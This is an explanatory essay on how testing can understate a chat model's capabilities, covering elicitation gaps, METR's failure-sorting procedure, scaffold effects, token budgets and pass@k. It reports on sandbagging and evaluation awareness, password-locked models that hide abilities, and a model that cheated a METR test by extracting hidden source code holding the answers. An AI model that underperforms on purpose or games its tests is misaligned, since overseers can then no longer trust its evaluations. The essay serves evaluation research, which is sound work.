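# Can testing or interpretability show that a chat model is more capable than its operators think?

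## What can change after a model has been tested

Before releasing a chat model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. They use the results to decide which safeguards it needs, or whether to release it at all. The testers have limited time and methods. After release, many more people use the model, with prompts, software and budgets that the testers never tried, and some of them get it to do things it failed to do in the tests. The operators then have to judge whether the first evaluation still holds.

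### How developers build a chat model

A chat model is built on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text and other data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers, the preferences of human raters, and mathematics or programming problems with right or wrong answers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples or rewards. Outsiders can also fine-tune a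 model if they have its weights or the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

The developer then builds a product around the weights. A system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's first message. Tools let it search the web or run code. Filters block harmful requests and answers. A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A *token budget* is the amount of text the model may read and write on one attempt at a task, and is a rough measure of the computing power spent. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

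A product's caution comes partly from its filters and partly from the model's weights. Lin (2026) warns in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against picturing post-training as a detachable layer over a neutral core, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Testers who switch off the filters may therefore still find that the model refuses some requests.

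### What a pre-release evaluation decides

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual testing procedure into four steps. First, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm. Then they design proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the harmful activity, such as finding the flaw in a sample program instead of breaking into a real network. Next, they try to get the model to do these tasks. Finally, if the model can do them, the developer takes a planned action, such as holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk. The test result may be the percentage of tasks solved or a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

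Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, the company plans filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights. If an evaluation wrongly puts a model below the threshold, people may get access to it without those protections.

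The third of the four steps, getting the model to do the task, is called *elicitation*. It means using prompting, tools, more compute or fine-tuning to get a model to show its full capability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) similarly defines it as technical work towards measuring the full range of what "can likely be attained". According to the European Commission, this part of the code concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers. The effort required therefore depends on who might misuse the model, and a test that is adequate when the concern is teenagers may not be enough when it is a well-funded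 criminal group.

### Three ways a model can seem to improve

Suppose a model failed a task in March and a user gets it to succeed in September. There are three quite different explanations.

The operator may have changed the weights since the test. Companies update their models after release, often by more fine-tuning, and can keep the same product name when they do. An earlier evaluation would then have tested a different version of the model. The EU code allows for this by noting that one model can exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards.

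The weights may also stay the same while the method improves. Someone may write a better prompt, add a search tool, give the model a store of notes, raise the token budget or fine-tune a copy. Lin gives a medical example. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points above doctors with conventional resources on diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 working alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. A later trial used the same cases and scoring but a new workflow, in which doctor and model each assessed the case before the model combined the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the gain to the workflow, since the model had not changed.

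The last possibility is that a more careful test in March would have given a higher result, even with the techniques available then. Perhaps the testing software had a bug, a time limit cut off attempts that were going well, or the graders counted refusals as inability.

An operator can tell some of these cases apart by rerunning the March test, unchanged, on the September version. A rise in the score beyond the ordinary variation between runs suggests new weights, or a change in a part of the product that the test did not hold constant. If the old test gives the same score as before but a new method gives a higher one, the method accounts for at least part of the gain. This check is not conclusive, because new weights could improve a skill that the old test did not measure. A dated record of versions is better evidence, but outside customers often do not have one.

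Probing a chat model with prompts does not change its weights, though people often assume it does, partly because chat products seem to remember things. Lin separates three kinds of memory. The weights hold what the model absorbed in training and stay fixed during use. The context is the conversation so far plus any documents the product has inserted, and the model can use an earlier example only while it remains in the context. External memory, such as logs and user profiles, sits outside the model, and the product can paste parts of it into later conversations. Ten thousand users searching for a clever prompt leave the weights unchanged unless the developer later trains on the logs, which produces a new version to evaluate. An outsider who fine-tunes the model changes the weights of a copy only.

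When a better method or a more careful test raises a model's score, people have learned more about what the model could already do. If that ability is dangerous, anyone who found the right method could have used it from the day the model was released.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A *capability* here means something a model can do under some feasible set-up of prompt, tools, compute and training, whether or not it does so by default. A *latent capability* is one that the weights already support but that has not yet appeared in ordinary use or testing.

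*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a similar account, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried", a word the paper defines precisely for machines. It identifies the model with its core function, the weights and architecture, and treats prompts, filters and scaffolds as background conditions that an experimenter may vary. Lin instead wants evaluators to test the deployed configuration as a whole. That suits a hospital that wants to know how well the product it has bought will work, but it is too narrow for assessing misuse, because a misuser can use a different scaffold. The EU code accordingly has developers consider versions with few or no safeguards as well as the widely used ones.

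*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter, counting a capability as present only if the average score over many similar questions and prompts is above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. It calls abilities latent if prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the model's internal computation) can bring them out, and absent if they need explicit training. Averaging makes sense for research on how models work, but for safety it would miss cases where only one odd prompt works. One is enough, because the person who finds it can publish it.

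A model's capability on a task is the highest success rate that the people one is worried about could get from it, using any set-up feasible for them. Testers try a few of these set-ups, so their best result cannot exceed that rate, apart from sampling error, but it can fall short. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what others could later get from the same model.

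A success shows that at least one set-up works, while a failure shows only that the set-up tested did not work and leaves open whether others would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives GPT-4 Turbo as an example. In the first published test on a set of programs with a common type of memory flaw, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first result gave no indication of this elicitation gap of at least 66 percentage points.

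Successes need checking too. A model may have seen the questions in training, exploited a loophole in the scoring or guessed correctly. One success in a thousand attempts is weak evidence of reliability, though it can matter a good deal to someone who can make a thousand attempts. A valid success sets a lower bound on capability only for the task tested, so success on a proxy task doesn't guarantee success on the real one. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out the complications of real work. This error is different from under-elicitation, and both can affect the same evaluation.

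### Must evaluators search better than attackers?

Developers want to argue that a model is safe from misuse because evaluators could not get it to do anything dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, argue that this reasoning works only if the evaluators would have found whatever an attacker could find, which requires them to be better at the search than every relevant attacker.

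Evaluators can, in principle, draw out more of a model's dangerous capabilities than attackers can. A developer can give them a version without safety training and let them fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only a monitored service. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, so a safety argument that relies on it also depends on the developer's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but doubt that they can match states. They add that a capable attacker has little reason to invest in a model weaker than its own staff, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a new scale. They judge it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or failed to draw out the models' full capabilities.

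Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem even harder for a model that might act harmfully on its own. With no human attacker to outdo, evaluators would have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached that limit.

All this seems right as an argument against guarantees, but operators rarely have guarantees, and an estimate can still guide a decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the test would find the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If the test would find it half the time, a failure lowers the chance to 11%, and if the test would find it one time in ten, the chance is still 18%. An operator could decide in advance to add safeguards whenever the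 estimate stays above, say, 5%. This is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that a failed evaluation is not strong evidence on its own.

The main question is whether anyone can know that detection rate. One source of evidence is the *password-locked model*, which researchers train to hide an ability unless a set phrase is present. Because they know the ability is there, they can check whether testers' methods find it. Another source is the record of how far scores on older models rose after their first tests. An operator can use this record to choose a *safety margin*, an allowance added to a measured capability for gains that later elicitation may bring. However, an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knows about, and past gains may not predict the effect of a new technique.

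### Testing behaviour and reading internals

Everything so far concerns behavioural testing, which means giving a model a task and examining its output. Interpretability researchers instead study the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, called its *activations*, for signs of what the model represents. They often use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement in the text is true. Harding and Sharadin allow that internal evidence can bear on capability claims, since many tasks require a model to track particular features of its input. But even when a probe detects the information needed for a task, the model may be unable to use that information to finish the task.

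### Whether it can and whether it will

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. In the standard model of test results, which they take from psychology, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item and a how sharply the outcome depends on the difference. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both get the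 item wrong even if their arithmetic is perfect. In experiments on six families of models, the researchers predicted results better from capability and propensity together than from either alone.

A model can fail a test of something it is able to do. It may have refused because of its safety training, or given a short answer where the task needed a long one. More worryingly, it may have recognized that it was being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and concealed its true capability (*sandbagging*). The EU code's definition of deception explicitly covers a model that detects a test and underperforms.

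Anthropic's policy suggests that an argument that a model won't commit sabotage can at first rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As that becomes harder to maintain, the argument will need other support, such as monitoring and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. A safe propensity is weaker protection against misuse by people, because they can change it. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights that refused many political questions. Independent groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to those questions, and the resulting versions refused less and kept their reasoning ability.

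## Testing with better prompts and tools

The easiest way to look for latent capabilities is to change the prompt, the amount of reasoning the model is allowed, the tools or the scaffold, without changing the weights. Anyone with an account can try a new prompt, and anyone who can program can add tools, so outsiders are likely to find these gains first.

### How much a prompt or a tool can add

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" before each answer from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems. The added sentence leads the model to write out intermediate steps, which become part of the text it works from when it gives the answer. Researchers call this *chain-of-thought*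 prompting. When the prompt instead contained eight worked examples, accuracy on MultiArith was 93.0% if the examples showed their reasoning and 33.8% if they didn't.

The sentence did not always help. It slightly lowered accuracy on one set of commonsense questions. On another, StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the model scored 54.3% with no reasoning when Kojima and colleagues changed only the words that asked for the final answer. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so 12.7% is far worse than guessing, and a tester who sees such a low score should first check for a problem with the test.

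Two years later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, retested a benchmark from Meta called CyberSecEval 2. Its makers had concluded that language models were some way from doing well at exploiting memory flaws in programs. The original test gave the model a whole source file and asked for an input that would break the program, in a fixed format that left no space for reasoning. The retest used a system called Project Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The system also checked each proposed solution automatically. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% in this retest.

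Glazunov and Brand also ran the old prompt up to 20 times per task, which separates the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts. The scores below are for buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. A perfect score is 1.00.

| Model | Old prompt, 1 attempt | Old prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
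| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The tools and the space to reason accounted for nearly all of the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from them, and Glazunov and Brand think smaller models have trouble chaining several tool calls together. But part of the problem was that the prompt left out the goal of the task, which was to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence stating this goal, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

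On the benchmark's harder set, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the tools account for less of the gain here. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16 in Meta's test. A more reliable crash detector doubled that to 0.32 with the old prompt, and Naptime raised it to 0.36 on a single attempt. Most of the remaining rise came from making 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the test programs had an easy, unintended crash. With that removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Naptime and 0.26 without it on one attempt, and 0.55 with it and 0.32 without it over 20 attempts.

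### METR's procedure

In both cases, researchers returned to a test whose results others had already published. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published guidelines for doing this work before anyone relies on the score. The aim is for evaluators to estimate how well a model could perform if others put in moderate further effort, without making all that effort themselves. The evaluators do the basic work, then look at the remaining failures and treat each one according to how easily someone could fix it.

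Basic preparation includes some fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and uses tools competently. The scaffold should at least allow chain-of-thought reasoning, provide a command line and handle tasks too long for the model's context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators should use whichever performs best. A new model that is worse than its predecessor at following instructions or formatting tool calls is probably not ready for testing.

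The evaluators then use two sets of tasks. They can try as many fixes as they like on the development set. They don't use the test set until the end, because a prompt tuned to particular tasks may raise the score on those tasks without raising it on others.

METR sorts failures into three classes. A *spurious* failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the model may refuse, or a bug in the scaffold may cut off the instructions. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. A *trade-off* has an easy fix for the current task that could hurt performance on other tasks. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause errors on tasks that need careful checking.

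If a failure is spurious and caused by the model's habits, an attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot it, and the model should err in the same direction each time. For example, a line in the prompt is probably enough to correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are. If the model sometimes underestimates difficulty and sometimes overestimates it, its judgement is probably poor, and METR would class the failure as real.

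On the development set, evaluators fix the spurious failures and try to reduce the others. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. On the test set, they may still correct spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, repairing the run at the point where it went wrong, or counting the run as a success. Real failures on the test set still count against the model. Evaluators can either correct trade-offs on the test set as if they were spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to reduce them on the development set and count any that remain against the model.

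### An invented example

Suppose a model attempts 40 test tasks once each and fails 20, scoring 50%. The evaluators read the 20 transcripts and class nine failures as spurious: four refusals, three runs with truncated instructions, and two in which the model gave up with most of its token budget left. They class another four as trade-offs, because the model spent its budget on checking in two of them and the browsing tool misread one website in the other two. The remaining seven are real failures of reasoning. When the evaluators repair and rerun the nine spurious cases, six succeed.

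| Treatment of the 20 failures | Successes out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 | 50% |
| Rerun the 9 spurious failures | 26 | 65% |
| Count all 9 spurious failures as successes | 29 | 72.5% |
| Count the 4 trade-offs as successes too | 33 | 82.5% |

METR's rules allow all three corrected scores. If the developer had planned to add safeguards at 70%, the choice of correction would determine whether it added them, so the evaluators should choose while they are still working on the development set. Rerunning gives the best estimate of what the model can do, but counting failures as successes is quicker and more cautious.

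### Sorting real failures

METR ran GPT-4o on 77 tasks with a simple scaffold and sorted the failed runs in this way. It classed 78 of the 152 failures (51%) as spurious, 6 (4%) as trade-offs and 68 (45%) as real. Some failures look odd given the model's evident skill. For example, when asked to recover a word from its cryptographic hash, GPT-4o wrote a sensible search script but submitted the word "fence" after a single attempt.

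To see how much repairs would help, METR took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion its reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, generated several possible next actions and continued from the first one without the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded, so counting all ten as successes would have overstated the gain considerably. But three of the six remaining failures happened because the model got stuck repeating itself, which might also be fixable. The sample is tiny, and METR drew it from tasks where it expected many spurious failures, so the 40% success rate can't be generalized to other spurious failures.

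### Red flags and the closing statement

Some patterns in the results suggest a problem. Success rates should fall fairly smoothly as tasks get harder, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. METR gives scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on a single task as an example of suspicious variation, which could come from crashes or ambiguous instructions. A much better score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have overfitted. If the total score falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming, because those corrections are meant to remove obstacles.

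Evaluators can also overestimate a model that cheats, which has become a serious problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator who gets a higher score from a new prompt should inspect the new successes as closely as the old failures.

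At the end, evaluators write up why each imperfect test run fell short. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have used is sufficient. They don't have to rule out every possible improvement, and METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find a large gain within a week.

METR would ideally have a second team try to beat the score, and would later compare the projected performance with what the model achieves. The second team's attempt comes closest to measuring the elicitation gap directly. If it raises a score from 65% to 67%, the declaration looks sound, but if it reaches 85%, the first team missed something large. However, teams with the same habits may overlook the same method, and specialists working for a few weeks will try only a small fraction of what thousands of users will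 try in a year.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three classes of failure behave as it expected. METR's *Resources* estimates that the work would take a small, experienced team about a month. It also warns that the result can be too low if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if evaluators dismiss real failures as spurious.

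METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in 2026, describes a routine in which staff choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures on a small development set, and then run each task in a larger test set six times. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. An outside evaluator may still have to rely partly on the developer's account of its own work. For example, METR based its risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. METR also found that o1-preview and o1-mini had not outperformed the best public model it had tested, but added that it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

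### When a developer skips the basics

A developer with full access to its model can still leave out simple techniques when testing it. In the October 2024 entry of a public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting or *best-of-N*, in which the model produces several answers and the testers keep the best. The company said its internal report had disclosed this, it believed the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low, and it was now tracking such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations, partly to avoid rushing this work.

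A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team later gave a different explanation: under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have pushed them over.

This is a better argument than the company's published one, but it depends on knowing roughly how much the missing techniques could add. Chain-of-thought prompting added 61 points on MultiArith in 2022. It would probably have added less to a 2024 chat model, which often wrote out its reasoning unprompted, but that is a guess, and Anthropic could easily have checked it by running both techniques on a sample of the tasks. When a model solves 2% of tasks and the threshold is 50%, such guesses can be far off without changing the conclusion, but relying on them would be reckless if the model solved 35%.

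### Gains after the basics

Once evaluators have covered the basics, further work on prompts and tools may improve results much less. METR measured this in 2024 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, web research and estimation. The pretrained version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of them using a simple scaffold with only a command line and Python. The June 2023 release solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

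METR then added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to perhaps 15 points. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

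Project Naptime's gain was probably larger because Meta's original test gave the model neither tools nor space to reason, while METR's simplest scaffold already provided both. METR's small gain is also limited evidence because METR had no access to GPT-4's weights, tried only some of the obvious techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. Its tasks also resembled the ordinary work for which OpenAI had already trained the model, and easy gains may be more common on dangerous tasks that a developer has not trained for. The 26-point figure could be too high because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained version.

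In February 2026, METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between two commercial coding agents and its own scaffolds, even though the agents' makers have put a great deal of work into them. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose and rate several actions before one goes ahead. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct on time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

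The comparison also produced spurious failures. The scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, which suits the product but is useless in an automated test with no user. METR suspected that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed the result. METR thinks small changes to its set-up, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could still bring moderate gains.

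### Are scaffold gains shrinking?

Results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, suggest that the choice of scaffold affects newer models' scores less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published scores, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two versions of the model, so this is not a controlled comparison.

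*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled experiment, reached a different result. It tested five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before starting. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 percentage points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the largest. But on the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7 got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

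These figures leave out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the 28-point gap falls to 14. ReAct also used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds used a search tool. Opus did about equally well in those two, so the change of tools may explain much of its gain. Whatever the reason for the gain, an operator who had tested only the ReAct version would have underestimated the model. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning mode off, and the gaps might be smaller with it on. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder questions was only 6 points.

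Other results show recent models gaining from a change of scaffold. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 20.5% when the researchers moved it from their general scaffold to Anthropic's own agent kit, though they tested only ten scenarios. Developers' own command-line agents consistently beat an open-source scaffold running the same model in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train other language models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% with its best scaffold and 53% with its worst, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 15, each run once.

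Better scaffolds seem to help less on tasks that a model can nearly always do, partly because there is little room for improvement. Harder tasks matter more when someone is looking for a dangerous new capability, and the evidence does not justify assuming that the gains will be smaller there. METR's null result with Claude Code and Codex shows that a well-built simple scaffold can match a commercial one on METR's tasks, but not that every simple scaffold can.

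### Equal scores from different tasks

A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a case on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The model must therefore have solved six tasks with each scaffold that it did not solve with the other, for a total of 38 across both. With the best available scaffold for each task, it solved all 39.

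Older models show the same pattern. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds running GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The five had 52 solved problems in common, and the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one of the others solved. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzed several benchmarks and estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds.

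When assessing misuse risk, the number of tasks solved with at least one scaffold is often more informative than the average, because an attacker needs only one that works. But some of that number is due to luck. A model that solves a task half the time may seem to benefit from a second scaffold just because its first attempt failed. Evaluators can check for this by giving the original scaffold the same number of extra attempts. If the model solves 38 tasks across five scaffolds and 37 across five runs of the original, the other scaffolds added very little. If it still solves only 32 with the original, the other scaffolds probably helped it solve tasks that repetition alone would have missed.

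## How much computing to allow in a test

Giving a model more computing power, by repeating attempts or letting each one run longer, can raise its score with no change to its weights, prompt or tools. Testers have to set a limit, and a user with a bigger budget can exceed it.

### A score is one point on a curve

For a given model and method, every token budget has its own score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the score at budget B as

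M_B = E[U(o_B)]

where o_B is the output the model produces within the budget, U is the mark that output earns, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's answers. Plotting M_B against B gives a *capability curve*. A published benchmark score is usually a single point on this curve, and readers often can't tell which one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token limit. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

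Testers can use the same runs for every point on the curve. They give each run a large budget, record how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task, and work out what the score would have been under a lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calls this the most credible comparison, because the model, tasks and runs are the same. But METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of ability that a model told it has a small budget may plan differently from the start. Cutting long runs short afterwards may therefore understate what the model can do on a small budget. METR doesn't know how large the effect is.

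To check whether a curve was still rising when the test stopped, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.3, converts the gain from a doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a model scores 57% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, g is about 10 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1 point. This standard is strict because it allows a rise of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three runs in 1,000. The curve also can't fall, because a solved task stays solved, so a few lucky successes late in the test can make it look as if it is still rising. In a small test, those late successes are worth reading individually.

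A flat curve can also mislead, because a model may stop long before its budget runs out. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. Raising the limit to 20 hours would not change their scores, so the curve would be flat, but a better prompt might keep them working longer. Testers can find such cases by recording why each run ended. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, about a third used them up.

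### Many attempts at the same task

*Pass@k* is the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is the main statistic in AISI's tests of models before release, according to *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Making exactly k attempts at each task would give a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each task they then calculate

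pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the results. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two attempts out of ten are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Rare successes add up quickly: a model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

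Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The training rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The trained models did much better than their base models on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems that the researchers held back from training.

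| Reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in another set. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes all the tests.

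An operator who sees a score rise from 10% to 28% after training may think the model has gained a new ability, but giving the base model 256 attempts at each task would have shown most of that ability. Evaluators with access to the base model should test it too, because it may occasionally solve tasks that the finished chat model never solves. This matters most if the developer has published the base model's weights.

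It is still unclear how far this result generalizes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training problems follow a curriculum. Yue and colleagues studied models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that answered in a single turn, and they left open whether much more training would change the outcome. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve a wider range of problems.

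Pass@k can exaggerate how useful a model is, because the user has to recognize the correct attempt. That is easy if the task is to write a program that runs, but much harder if checking an answer takes a week in a laboratory. METR cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic checker, the usual ways of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred attempts. With enough attempts, even random text would eventually contain the answer, so k should be a number of attempts that someone could realistically run. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes a stricter measure that requires at least t correct answers in k attempts. A model with a 5% success rate has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 9% chance of succeeding at least twice.

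### AISI's tests on seven benchmarks

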